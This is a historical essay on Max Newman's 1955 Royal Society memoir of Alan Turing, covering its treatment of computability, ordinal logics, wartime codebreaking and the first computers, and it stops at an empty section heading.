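# Max Newman's 1955 Royal Society memoir of Alan Turing

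## What is the memoir, and why did Newman write it?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who developed a theory of what machines can compute, broke German ciphers in the Second World War, designed one of the first computers, and later proposed a chemical theory of how living things take shape. In November 1955, seventeen months after Turing died, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published an eleven-page account of his life and work by Max Newman. Newman was professor of mathematics at Manchester and had been Turing's teacher, wartime colleague and head of department. Newman's *Alan Mathison Turing, 1912-1954* (1955) was the first full description of Turing's work. Apart from a 1959 biography by Turing's mother, few comparable accounts appeared until the 1970s.

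### A new title in 1955

The Royal Society has printed obituaries of its members, called Fellows, since 1830. At first someone, often the president, read them aloud at the Society's Anniversary meeting, and they were unsigned until the 1880s, according to the series history in the French library catalogue Sudoc, under *Biographical memoirs of Fellows of the Royal Society*. In 1932 the Society started a separate periodical for them, *Obituary Notices of Fellows of the Royal Society*. It did so because the president's annual address had room for only a paragraph or so on each dead Fellow, according to *The Royal Society's other journals*, by historians at the University of St Andrews.

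Newman's memoir is in volume 1 of *Biographical Memoirs of Fellows of the Royal Society*, at pages 253 to 263, with a plate, according to the Royal Society's catalogue. Only the name and numbering of the series were new. The Scholarly Societies Project's entry for the series lists it as a continuation of *Obituary Notices*, which had reached its ninth volume in 1954. An online bibliography of medical history, in its entry for the series, quotes the Society's explanation for the change. The notices had grown from short, traditional obituaries into "biographical essays of record", and the Society wanted a title to match. The same volume includes memoirs of the physicists Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi.

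The Society commissions these memoirs, usually from a former colleague or student who can judge the science. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science's *Biographical Memoirs of Fellows of the Royal Society* describes them as "written by scientists for scientists", with the life as a supporting part. Most end with a list of the subject's publications. The philosopher Crease (2023) writes in *Memorializing the great*, an article on why such pieces are hard to get right, that the aim is a "definitive account".

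In 1955 the readers were mostly other Fellows. The St Andrews historians class the series among the periodicals that the Society aimed at its own members and that earned little money. In the mid-1950s a new sales team was only beginning to look for outside subscribers. Newman could therefore assume that his readers would follow a technical argument and that many of them had never met Turing. The readership is now much wider. Since January 2020 the Society has made the memoirs free to read from the day of publication, and Shoosmith (2020), in *Be inspired by generations of science history*, lists Turing's first among those a newcomer might start with.

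### Twenty years of Newman and Turing

Newman was fifteen years older than Turing and made his name in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that stay the same when the shapes are stretched or bent. He became a Fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, in 1923 and a university lecturer in 1927. The dates of his career come mostly from *M. H. A. Newman*, an obituary by Hilton (1986), a younger colleague at both Bletchley and Manchester. Around the spring of 1935, Turing came to Newman's advanced course on the foundations of mathematics. There he encountered the decision problem, the German mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical process can tell, for any formula of a logical system, whether it is provable.

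Turing gave Newman a draft of an answer in April 1936. According to the profile *Max Newman* (2013), in Communications of the ACM, Newman pressed successfully for the London Mathematical Society to publish the paper, and enlisted the American logician Alonzo Church to help arrange a stay for Turing at Princeton. Turing was there from 1936 to 1938. Newman spent 1937–38 at the Institute for Advanced Study in the same town, so they overlapped for a year.

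Newman and Turing wrote one paper together, the six-page "A formal theorem in Church's theory of types", published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1942. A theory of types sorts the objects of logic into levels to prevent paradoxes of self-reference. When the paper appeared, Turing had been at Bletchley Park, the government's secret codebreaking centre, for more than two years. Newman joined him there in September 1942 and soon headed the section that would use Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine.

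When the war ended, Newman moved to the Fielden chair of mathematics at Manchester, where he planned to build a computer. In February 1946 he wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann, "I am of course in close touch with Turing." Copeland and Proudfoot quote the letter in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. Turing was then at the National Physical Laboratory near London, designing a rival machine. He came to Manchester in October 1948 as Reader, a senior post just below professor, and as deputy director of the university's Computing Machine Laboratory, and he stayed there until his death.

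Newman was the natural choice to write the memoir, given the custom of the series. He had been a Fellow since 1939, understood the logic at first hand, and had already written Turing's obituary for the *Manchester Guardian*. He later wrote two longer memoirs for the Society, on the mathematicians Hermann Weyl (24 pages) and Henry Whitehead (15 pages).

The memoir gained a good deal from Newman's firsthand knowledge of Turing's work, which no journalist or later historian had. Newman had known the 1936 argument from its first draft and had worked in the same formal logic. As head of department for the last six years of Turing's life, he had also seen what Turing took up and what he dropped.

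Newman's closeness to Turing also had drawbacks. He knew far more about the war than he could print. He was also reticent about himself. The profile in Communications of the ACM describes his habit of understating his own contribution, and the memoir bears this out. Newman writes that Turing began to work in logic in 1935 but doesn't mention that Turing had been attending his lectures. He names the engineers F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn as the builders of the Manchester computer but leaves out that he had raised the money for it. A reader who knew nothing of Newman would not guess from these passages that he had witnessed the events, let alone that he had a stake in them.

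A subtler difficulty is that Newman ranked Turing's achievements by his own standards. The mathematician and Turing biographer Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, calls the memoir a document about Turing "but also about Newman and his Cambridge-mindedness", by which he means a pure mathematician's sense of which problems are serious. The criticism is partly fair, though Newman's rankings do not fit it completely.

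### The plan of the memoir and its informants

Newman opens with a paragraph assessing Turing's whole career, then tells his life chronologically, from family and school to Manchester. He then returns to the beginning in a section headed "Scientific work", which has four parts: mathematical logic, three mathematical papers, computing machines, and the chemical theory of growth. The memoir ends with a bibliography of Turing's writings.

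Although the memoir is divided by subject, Newman argued against the impression that Turing flitted from one field to another. Hodges credits him with trying to show a unity in Turing's thought across the usual line between pure and applied mathematics. The four parts do not get equal care, however. Hodges observes that Newman gave far more attention to Turing's 1939 work on ordinal logics than to computers. Ordinal logics were a scheme for going beyond the limits of any single logical system by building ever stronger ones.

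Newman thanks five people for help: Robin Gandy, J. H. Wilkinson, Bernard Richards, N. E. Hoskin and Turing's mother, Sara. He credits Hoskin for the account of the biology, so on that subject the memoir has the authority of Hoskin more than of Newman. For the others the likeliest guide is what each of them knew:

| Informant | Connection with Turing | Part of the memoir it probably supports |
|---|---|---|
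| Sara Turing | Mother | Family, childhood and school |
| Robin Gandy | Friend and doctoral student | Logic, and Turing's character |
| J. H. Wilkinson | Colleague at the National Physical Laboratory | The computer designed there |
| Bernard Richards | Student at Manchester | The theory of growth |
| N. E. Hoskin | Worked with Richards on the papers Turing left unfinished | The biology, by Newman's own acknowledgement |

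Gandy's inclusion on this list matters most for the portrait of Turing's character. The IT History Society's *Robin Oliver Gandy* records that he worked with Turing during the war on a project to encipher speech. He later wrote a doctorate under Turing. Newman had been Turing's senior in every post they shared, but Gandy could tell him what Turing was like with a friend.

### How Turing worked

The most vivid pages of the memoir concern Turing's habits of work. Much of this narrative is also on the web in the IEEE Computer Society's *Alan Mathison Turing*, which reprints whole paragraphs of Newman nearly word for word but slips in changes without marking them. (The words "Bletchley Park", for instance, stand in a sentence where Newman in 1955 could not have put them.)

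Newman traces Turing's working habits as an adult back to Sherborne, the boarding school he entered in 1926. There Turing already liked best the problems that let him combine theory with experiments he could do by hand, using whatever apparatus was available. He also strongly preferred "working everything out from first principles instead of borrowing from others". Newman says this habit gave Turing's work its freshness, but also slowed him down and later "made him a difficult author to read".

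Turing's early career seems to bear out Newman's remark about lost time. Turing took only a second class in the first part of the Cambridge mathematics examinations because, in Newman's view, he would not spend time on subjects that bored him. In 1935, when Turing was 22, King's College elected him a fellow for a dissertation on the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small independent random effects tends to follow a bell-shaped curve. He did not know that others had recently proved the theorem, and proved it again on his own.

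Newman found the same habit outside mathematics. Turing took up long-distance running after the war and came fifth in the Amateur Athletic Association marathon of 1947. He also used running as transport, covering the nine miles or so from the laboratory at Teddington to technical meetings in north London when buses and trains were tedious.

Robin Addie, an army signals officer, independently supports Newman's description of Turing with apparatus. Addie gave Turing a room and components at a radio station near Bletchley in 1944. Decades later he described Turing bent over an "electrified bird's nest" of parts held up by blobs of solder, pushing a hot iron into it with several hundred volts still on, and carrying on despite sparks and blown fuses. Newman could not have used this story in 1955 because the work was secret.

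Newman reports that colleagues at the Manchester laboratory brought Turing their mathematical problems, which he solved with a mixture of heavy analysis and intuitive short cuts. To Newman, this showed that Turing was at heart "more of an applied than a pure mathematician". He writes in the memoir's opening paragraph that Turing died when, "after some years of scientific indecision, since the end of the war", he had at last found in the chemical theory of growth and form the theme that gave his abilities "the fullest scope". Calling Turing an applied mathematician was therefore not faint praise, even from a topologist.

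Newman ranks Turing's theory of biological growth, which was barely begun, above everything Turing did in the years of indecision, when he designed a computer, worked out methods of programming and wrote his best-known paper on machine intelligence. Hodges's "Cambridge-mindedness" may explain why Newman ranked computer design low, but it doesn't explain why he ranked the growth theory high. That theory relied on long machine calculations, which were hardly a Cambridge purist's idea of serious mathematics either. Newman seems to have asked which subject used the most of Turing's gifts at once, and he was well placed to judge because he had watched Turing change direction in Newman's own department.

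### The obituaries of 1954, and two silences

The unsigned obituary in The Times, *Alan Turing*, took the same view. It called the growth theory a fragment, "tragically interrupted", and held that Turing would have made much greater discoveries but for such accidents. Both texts also describe the war as a loss to mathematics and place that loss when Turing was between 27 and 33. The Times describes Turing arguing with people who saw an "unbridgeable gap" between brains and machines, and Newman writes of an "impassable gulf". Either one person wrote both texts or one was a source for the other, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

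The Times reported that Turing was interested in building a universal machine, a single machine able to do the work of any other, when he first described it in the 1930s. The narrative of Newman's memoir does not mention this interest. The Times was less reliable on small matters. It dated the OBE Turing received for his war work to 1941, while the IEEE Computer Society gives 1946.

Other notices came from people who also helped with the memoir. Entry *AMT/A/6* in the archive catalogue of King's College, Cambridge, lists Newman's corrected manuscript for the *Manchester Guardian*, Gandy's notice for *Nature*, and another piece Gandy wrote for *The Times*, which did not print it. Another entry, *AMT/A/14*, lists a copy of a school magazine's obituary from autumn 1954 with corrections by Sara Turing, who was evidently watching what people published about her son.

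Newman's memoir refers to Turing's "sudden death" but mentions neither its cause nor his criminal conviction. The Times also omitted both. In 1952 a court convicted Turing for a homosexual relationship, then a crime in Britain, and he accepted treatment with female hormones as an alternative to prison. He died of cyanide poisoning, and the inquest ruled it suicide. *Alan Turing*, a biographical page in the University of North Texas web archive, notes that his mother and some others believed it was an accident.

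Consideration for Sara Turing, whom Newman was thanking for her help, would have been reason enough to avoid the word suicide. As for the conviction, Hodges says that a British obituary could no more mention the trial than a Russian one could have. Newman was following the manners of 1955, and it would be unjust to single him out for it. Still, the memoir leaves later readers with a career that breaks off without explanation, and writers who reused its narrative had to find the ending elsewhere. The IEEE Computer Society's page, which follows Newman closely for paragraphs, reports the conviction correctly but then names the wrong poison, strychnine.

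Newman rarely spoke of Turing after finishing the memoir. When Hodges began asking questions in 1977, he found that everyone who had known Turing remembered his trial and death, but none had talked about them.

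## How does the memoir explain computability?

Newman opens his survey of Turing's scientific work with mathematical logic. In the 1920s Hilbert's school hoped to find one general procedure for deciding whether any theorem, once written out fully in symbols, was true or false. Newman compares this procedure to the philosopher's stone.

### What Gödel left open

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic has some statement that it neither proves nor refutes. Newman explains that this means truth cannot be the same thing as provability in any single system. But there might still be a mechanical way to tell whether a given system proves a formula A, proves not-A, or proves neither. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, think it is historically more correct to describe the decision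 problem as this question about provability than as the question about truth found in some popular accounts. Newman's account shows how the question about truth gave way to the one about provability.

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing showed the same gap by supposing the opposite of Gödel's result, that for every formula A the system proved either A or not-A. A machine could then solve the decision problem by listing the provable formulae one after another until A or not-A turned up. Gödel's theorem blocks this method, because for some formulae the search would never end, but it does not rule out a cleverer method.

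Proving that no method exists requires an exact definition of a method, whereas proving that one exists only requires producing it. Newman reports that when asked "what is a mechanical process?", Turing gave what Newman calls the characteristic answer that it is something a machine can do. He adds that by 1955 it was hard to realise "how bold an innovation it was" to bring talk of paper tapes, and patterns punched in them, into the foundations of mathematics. The punched patterns are Newman's addition, since Turing's machines of 1936 print and erase symbols, whereas the Manchester computer of the 1950s read punched tape.

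The memoir leaves out Newman's own part in this. In a 1975 interview he said he believed that "it all started" with a lecture in the 1935 course that Turing attended. He recalled telling the class that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and thought he "may even have said a machine can do it". The memory was forty years old and hesitant, but if it is right, the answer that the memoir calls characteristic of Turing had a source in Newman's lecture. Newman claimed only to have given a hint, and credited Turing with the extraordinary step of turning the notion into a perfectly general definition.

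### The table of rules and the universal machine

Turing reached the definition by imagining a person, called a "computer" in 1936, calculating with pencil and paper. The paper can be treated as a strip divided into squares. The person uses a finite number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and have only a finite number of relevant "states of mind". Their next step depends on the symbols in view and their state of mind. A machine can imitate each of these steps, so Turing argued that a machine can compute whatever a person can compute by rule. For readers uneasy about states of mind, he offered an alternative in which the person stops after every step and writes a note explaining how to continue.

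A Turing machine is therefore fully specified by a finite table. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a blank square after each. Here it is with the plain letters that Jack Copeland uses in his guide to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004):

| State | Symbol on the square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
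| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

Turing then put such tables into a standard code, which turns each one into a string of symbols or a whole number. The table above becomes a number of 47 digits. A coded table can be written on a tape. The universal machine starts with another machine's coded table on its tape and works out that machine's successive positions, looking up the relevant rule each time and printing the digits that machine would have printed. This idea later mattered to the builders of real computers, but in 1936 Turing used it in an impossibility proof.

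### The unsolvable problem as Newman states it

Newman's version of the proof needs only the universal machine, U. The problem is to find one mechanical method that determines whether U will ever print a digit when started on a tape with a given pattern of symbols. The answer is obvious for many patterns, but the method must be correct for all of them.

Suppose such a method exists. Some machine can then carry it out, and since U can do the work of any machine, some pattern P makes U carry it out. When the tape holds P followed by another pattern, U works out whether that other pattern, on its own, would ever make U print.

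Now use P to build a further pattern, D. When the tape bears D followed by any pattern g, U does the following:

1. It copies g, so as to have "g followed by g".
2. It applies P to "g followed by g", silently: all the working is in symbols that do not count as digits.
3. If P's verdict is that "g followed by g" never leads to a digit, U prints a digit. If the verdict is that it does, U runs on for ever without printing one.

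The pattern g can be anything, including D itself. In that case the tape reads "D followed by D", which is also the pattern to which U applies P. If P finds that this tape never leads to a digit, U prints one. If P finds that it does, U never prints. So "D followed by D" makes U print exactly when it does not, and this contradiction shows that no such P exists. Step 2 must not print any digits, because if P's own working printed them, "D followed by D" would always print something and there would be no contradiction.

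### What Turing had proved

Newman's argument is sound, but it differs from the one in Turing's paper and addresses a different problem. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints digits for ever, and circular if it prints only finitely many. He needed endless printing because he was studying computable numbers, whose infinite decimals a machine can write out digit by digit. Newman drops this requirement and asks only whether a machine ever prints a digit.

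A slightly adapted example from Hamkins and Nenu shows the difference. A machine searches for pairs of primes that differ by two and prints a digit for each pair it finds. It meets Newman's condition as soon as it finds 3 and 5, but whether it is circle-free in Turing's sense depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

In his proof, Turing supposes that a machine could tell from any table whether the machine it describes is circle-free. That machine could then be used to build another, H, which goes through the whole numbers in order and tests whether each is the code of a circle-free machine. When H finds the nth circle-free machine, it computes that machine's first n digits and writes down the nth. Every stage ends, so H prints for ever and is circle-free. H must therefore eventually reach its own code number. If H is, say, the hundredth circle-free machine on the list, it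 must then write down the hundredth digit that H itself prints. To find that digit, it must run through its own work up to this point, where it again meets the instruction to find the hundredth digit. It never gets past this instruction, so H is not circle-free, which is a contradiction.

Turing knew of a shorter proof, in which the machine changes each digit it copies, and this leads directly to a contradiction. He thought the proof "perfectly sound" but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". Newman uses the kind of argument Turing had decided to avoid, since his D does the opposite of whatever P predicts.

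Turing next showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, say 0. Suppose one could. Any machine M has a series of variants. The first prints some other mark in place of M's first 0, the second does so for M's first two 0s, and so on. A machine G could then test the variants in turn and print 0 if and only if it found one that never prints 0. G would never print 0 exactly when M prints infinitely many 0s, so testing G would show whether M does. The same method works for 1s, and the two tests together would determine whether M is circle-free, which the first proof showed no machine can do.

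This second problem is nearly the same as Newman's. Hamkins and Nenu call it the printing problem and regard it as the closest Turing came to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Textbooks often credit the 1936 paper with solving the halting problem, although the word "halt" does not occur in it. Newman's question is equivalent to the halting problem. Given a machine, one can build another that stops as soon as the first prints a digit, and given a program, one can build a machine that runs it without printing any digits, then prints one if the program stops. Deciding whether a machine is circle-free is strictly harder than either problem, so proving that it is undecidable is, perhaps surprisingly, a weaker result.

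Newman therefore gave his readers a stronger theorem with a shorter proof. Hamkins and Nenu present a direct, self-referential proof for the printing problem as an improvement on Turing's, which went through circle-free machines unnecessarily. Newman's 1955 proof already took this direct approach. He was not the first to argue this way. The American logician Stephen Kleene had published a self-referential proof about machines that stop in 1952. The name "halting problem" came later, in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Newman's change improves the mathematics, but his argument does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper.

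### From printing to the decision problem

The last step expresses a fact about a machine as a formula. If U prints a digit, it does so after finitely many moves, and a formal system of arithmetic can prove this by setting out the record of those moves. If U never prints, a system that proves only truths cannot prove that it does. So U prints exactly when a certain formula is provable, and a method for deciding provability would also decide which tapes make U print. No method can do that, so none can decide provability.

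Newman draws this conclusion for a formal system of number theory, which he calls Z. Turing instead used first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", which has no numbers built in. His formula for each machine therefore had to state what it means for one position to follow another, and he remarked that the absence of integers made the proofs rather long. He also made minor errors in these formulae and published a correction. Neither man could have used the circle-free problem directly for this step, because no finite record can show that a machine prints for ever.

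### Church's priority and the three definitions

Newman gives priority to Alonzo Church, who had reached the same negative answer at Princeton using a different definition. He says Church's offprint reached Cambridge at about the time Turing's paper was ready, and the letters of 1936 support this. On 4 May Newman had not yet been able to attend to Turing's theory, according to the archive summary of one of Turing's letters (King's College Cambridge, *AMT/K/1/38*). The London Mathematical Society received the paper on 28 May. The next day Turing wrote that he had sent it in, that Church had just published on the same subject, and that he and Newman thought the methods different enough to justify a second paper (summarised in King's College Cambridge, *AMT/K/1/40*). On 31 May Newman wrote to Church that the offprint had been a painful surprise to Turing, who had worked entirely independently.

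According to the *Dictionary of National Biography* entry, reproduced on MacTutor as *Turing, Alan Mathison*, Church's result became known just as Turing showed his own to Newman in April. The May letters suggest a slower sequence, in which Newman had the draft for some weeks before he could study it. The memoir dates Turing's paper to 1937, but Copeland establishes from the journal's title pages that it came out in two parts, on 30 November and 23 December 1936.

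Newman then reports that three definitions of a calculable function had turned out to be equivalent. Church's used the lambda calculus, a notation in which one calculates by rewriting formulae according to fixed rules. Gödel's "general recursive" functions are those whose values one can derive step by step from a set of equations. The third definition was Turing's, and in an appendix dated August 1936 he sketched a proof that it was equivalent to Church's. The correct date for Gödel's definition is 1934, when he gave it in lectures at Princeton, as his 1931 paper used a narrower class of functions.

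The agreement of three such different definitions is good evidence that they capture the ordinary idea of a mechanical process. It can't be a proof, because the ordinary idea is not mathematical, and Turing himself wrote that all arguments on the point must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Newman found Turing's definition the most convincing of the three, and Church's agreement suggests that this was not just a teacher's partiality. In the review that gave Turing machines their name, Church granted that Turing's version had the advantage that one sees at once that it matches the everyday notion. The review is quoted in *Alan Turing Publishes "On Computable Numbers"*, on the website History of Information.

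### Ordinal logics

Newman then turns to Turing's Princeton doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals". Besides incompleteness, Gödel had shown that no consistent, sufficiently strong system can prove its own consistency. One can therefore strengthen such a system by adding an axiom that states it is consistent. The new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one repeats the step.

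The chain that Newman describes continues past all the finite steps. One can combine everything in those systems to form a new system at stage ω (omega), then add a consistency axiom to reach stage ω+1. Numbers that count past infinity in this way are called ordinals. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform mechanical way of attaching a formal system to each representation of such an ordinal.

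The same ordinal can have many representations, for instance different programs that generate the steps below it. Turing wanted an ordinal logic to be complete, meaning that every true statement of the relevant kind has a proof somewhere along the chain. He also wanted it to be invariant, meaning that what one can prove at a given stage depends on the ordinal and not on how it is represented. Newman states Turing's main negative result, that no ordinal logic is both complete and invariant.

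Turing did achieve completeness alone, for statements that every whole number passes some test a machine can carry out. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that he did not need to go beyond ω+1. The proof shows why this result does not overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although it sounds as if it does.

The argument starts with a true statement of this kind, that every number passes a certain test. A rule then defines a list of systems. At step n, the rule checks the numbers up to n, and if they all pass, it adds the ordinary nth system to the list. If one fails, it instead adds the system S that comes after the whole list, which contains everything in the list together with an axiom that the list is consistent. (The rule refers to its own outcome, but a standard technique makes this legitimate.) S can prove the statement by contradiction.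 If some number failed the test, the list would contain S and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem the list would then be inconsistent, contrary to the axiom of S. Therefore every number passes.

No number fails, so the list is the ordinary series of systems and S stands at stage ω+1. But one can know this only by already knowing that every number passes, so the difficulty of proving the theorem has moved to recognizing the ordinal from the way it is written. Invariance fails because, if every way of writing ω+1 gave the same theorems, a single system would prove all the true statements of this kind, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

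Turing had hoped to extend his result to harder statements. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman showed that a chain of Turing's type cannot prove every truth of arithmetic, but that a chain with a somewhat stronger rule for adding axioms can. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), he used Turing's device of building the truth of a statement into the notation, and he emphasised that such results have limited value as a source of knowledge. Pakhomov and colleagues go further and call Feferman's completeness theorem a negative result. Since a bounded stretch of ordinals is enough to prove every truth, how far along the ordinals a proof has to go does not measure how hard the statement is.

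None of this was available to Newman in 1955, but Turing had already conceded in his 1939 paper that no such logic can be wholly mechanical. He hoped to confine the non-mechanical part to recognising that a given formula represents an ordinal, a judgement he left to the mathematician's intuition. Hodges therefore reads the thesis as a study of what the mind does when it is not following a rule. In Turing's proof, however, that judgement is as hard to make as the original theorem is to prove.

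### The oracle

In a short section of the same paper, Turing imagined a different way past the limits of machines, an "oracle" that answers questions no machine can answer. He did not explain how it works, except to say that it cannot be a machine. An ordinary Turing machine can consult it during a calculation. Newman singles out the oracle and observes that it resembles the point in a proof at which a mathematician "has an idea" rather than applying a known method.

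This comparison is Newman's own. Turing discussed intuition in connection with ordinals, not the oracle. The comparison is also loose, because an oracle answers every question of its kind correctly, while a mathematician's idea may be wrong or never come. Still, Newman was better placed than most to guess what Turing had in mind, because the two discussed these matters around 1940 in letters that Copeland prints in *The Essential Turing*.

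Newman's simplified account of the 1936 paper obscures a link between the two papers. The oracle answers questions about whether something happens infinitely often. Whether a machine is circle-free, in Turing's strict sense, is such a question, so the oracle could solve the problem that Turing had proved no machine could solve. Turing then repeated his 1936 argument for machines equipped with an oracle and found that none of them can determine which machines of that kind are circle-free.

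## Is the memoir right about the war and the first computers?

Newman covers Turing's war in a few lines. He writes that duties for the Foreign Office took up all of Turing's time for six years, in congenial company and with "a mild routine" to shape the day. This is true but incomplete. Bletchley Park did come under the Foreign Office, and Newman was not free to say what went on there.

Newman knew a great deal about Turing's war work. Late in 1939 Turing completed the logical design of the Bombe, a machine that searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. Anderson (2007), in *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?*, counts 211 Bombes in service by late spring 1945, with a staff of nearly two thousand. In 1942 Turing also worked briefly on a second German cipher machine, made by the firm Lorenz. He found that adding each letter of a message to the next, in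 the binary code that teleprinters use, exposed hidden patterns. Copeland and Proudfoot trace the entire machine-based attack on the Lorenz cipher back to this discovery.

Newman led that attack. His first machines, the Robinsons, compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other a pattern from the cipher, but the tapes did not reliably stay in step. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, solved the problem with Colossus, which generated the cipher patterns electronically so that only the message tape had to move. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second and counted how often they met a logical condition that the operators set with plugs and switches. About ten of the machines were in place by the end of the war. Colossus was electronic and digital, but it did not store its instructions, so the operators had to reset the plugs and switches for each new task.

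Readers in 1955 therefore could not know that Turing and Newman had both seen electronic digital machines at work about two years before ENIAC, the first large American one, began running. They had no reason to question Newman's account of the end of the war, when he says many circumstances turned Turing's attention to the new automatic computing machines. Newman describes these as in principle realisations of Turing's universal machine, "though their designers did not yet know of Turing's work".

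### The ACE and the Manchester years

Newman credits Turing with the first plan of the ACE. Turing set it out in a 48-page report, "Proposed Electronic Calculator", which writers date to 1945 or 1946. Anderson uses both years. Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in the autumn of 1945, and Copeland and Proudfoot place the report at the end of that year. The 1946 date probably arose because the laboratory's executive committee considered the report early that year. The design itself dates from the last months of 1945, some months after the EDVAC report.

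Turing's report contained circuit designs, specimen programs and a cost estimate. For memory he chose mercury delay lines, tubes in which digits circulate as pulses of sound, so the machine can read a number only as it emerges. If the instructions were stored in order, the machine would often have to wait for the next one, so Turing placed each instruction where it would emerge just when the machine needed it. Unlike the EDVAC, the ACE had no central unit for arithmetic. To add two numbers, a program sent them to a particular place in the memory, where their sum formed.

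The laboratory was slow to build the machine, and Turing resigned in May 1948. Newman writes that at Manchester Turing worked first on subroutines, the reusable blocks of instructions used to build longer programs, and then on numerical analysis, the study of methods of calculation and their errors. Turing had started on both before he arrived. While waiting for the ACE, he and his group had written a library of mathematical programs for it.

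Newman also summarises Turing's 1948 paper on rounding errors in elimination, the standard way of solving a set of linear equations. Elimination uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from all the other equations, then the second equation to remove the second unknown from those that remain, and so on until the last equation has only one unknown. Solving that equation and working backwards gives the rest. A machine keeps a fixed number of digits, so it rounds at every step, and each step starts from the rounded results of the one before. In 1943 the American statistician Harold Hotelling had estimated that the error might grow fourfold with each additional unknown. A calculation with a hundred unknowns would then need about sixty extra digits to be safe, which would have made elimination almost useless on a computer.

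Turing found that the errors in elimination are normally moderate and that "no exponential build-up need occur". Newman correctly reports that elimination does not usually produce the large errors that people had predicted. He was right to limit the claim to the usual case, since one can construct equations for which the errors do grow exponentially. When the answer is badly wrong, it is often because small changes in the equations greatly change their solution. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If the last number is 2.0002 instead, the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. Every method has trouble with such equations, and Turing introduced the term "condition number" for a measure of this sensitivity.

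### Randell's inquiry

The clause about the designers came into question in the early 1970s. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, was collecting documents on the origins of the computer when a colleague asked why his list did not include Turing. Randell knew of the 1936 paper and of the ACE, but could see no connection between them. His *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972) compared Newman's statement with two accounts that did not fit it. One was an obituary claiming that the actuary William Phillips and John Womersley, later head of mathematics at the National Physical Laboratory, had started designing the ACE in 1943. The other came from Lord Halsbury, who had written that Turing and von Neumann met during the war and developed the idea of the modern computer together. Halsbury could not remember who had told him this.

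Randell also wrote to Donald Michie, who had worked in Newman's section at Bletchley Park. Michie replied that the implication of Newman's notice was "quite misleading", but that this depended on the meaning of "computer". If it meant a stored-program machine, the implication was fair, because nobody except perhaps Charles Babbage had conceived of one before the ENIAC engineers Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. If it meant any fast electronic digital machine, Turing had known such equipment well during the war, years before ENIAC.

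Flowers confirmed that the wartime machines were electronic and digital, with wired programs. One had levers that allowed very limited variable programming. He said that Turing and others had provided the requirements, though Michie added in a second letter that Turing was not directly involved in designing the electronic machines. Flowers thought the main benefit was experience, which let the engineers go straight ahead with developing stored-program computers when these "became known to us". His wording suggests that the idea of storing the program did not come from Colossus.

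The strongest testimony against Newman's clause came from Stanley Frankel, a physicist who had worked with von Neumann at Los Alamos. Frankel recalled that in about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann knew Turing's 1936 paper, considered it fundamentally important and urged him to study it. Von Neumann also told him firmly that the basic conception of the computer was Turing's, apart from what Babbage and others had anticipated. Frankel was writing nearly thirty years later, but he was describing his own introduction to the paper and had no obvious stake in British priority. He doesn't say what von Neumann did with the idea when working on the EDVAC.

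Randell concluded that by 1943 a group under Newman, with which Turing was associated, had a working special-purpose electronic computer. He also concluded that at least three postwar British computer projects had direct links to it. He could not confirm that Turing and von Neumann had met during the war, or establish how the idea of the stored program had reached Britain. He credited the idea jointly to Eckert, Mauchly, von Neumann and their colleagues.

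Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify the wartime machines, and Heath refused in January 1972. The government released photographs of Colossus in October 1975 and allowed Randell to interview its designers. He presented their story at a conference in Los Alamos in June 1976, with Mauchly in the audience. In *A Turing Enigma*, Randell (2012) agrees with the general view that the wartime meeting with von Neumann is a legend.

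### Hodges's criticism and Newman's letter

In a 2013 comment on the memoir, Hodges argued that secrecy had led Newman to mislead readers when he could have simply left out the war. The memoir suggests that other people invented computers without knowing Turing's work, and that Turing joined in afterwards. Hodges objects that Turing was one of the designers. The memoir supports this objection, since it credits Turing with the first plan of the ACE, which means that at least one designer knew Turing's work.

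Hodges also points to a letter of 8 February 1946, in which Newman told von Neumann that he had become very interested in electronic devices over the past two or three years. By "about eighteen months ago", or around August 1944, Newman had decided to start a machine unit when he got out of his war work. He said he decided this before he knew anything about the American work or the National Physical Laboratory's plans. He said he was "still a bit cramped in discussing the past", and asked von Neumann "not to put 2 and 2 together too accurately".

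The letter is strong evidence of Newman's intentions, because he wrote it only eighteen months after the decision it describes. It shows that Newman, who had known about the universal machine since 1936, was planning to build computers before the EDVAC report existed. But it doesn't specify what kind of machine he had in mind in 1944, and he called himself "a complete beginner".

Hodges goes further and infers that Newman and Turing must have discussed at Bletchley how to build a universal machine with electronics. The letter mentions no such talks, and Newman's remark that he was in close touch with Turing refers to early 1946. The inference is still probably right, because both men were thinking about the subject in the same place. Copeland and Proudfoot report that Newman showed Flowers the 1936 paper while Flowers was designing Colossus, and according to Sara Turing, her son had been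 discussing plans for a universal computer for at least a year before 1945. Neither account records a conversation between Newman and Turing on the subject.

### Can Newman's statement be defended?

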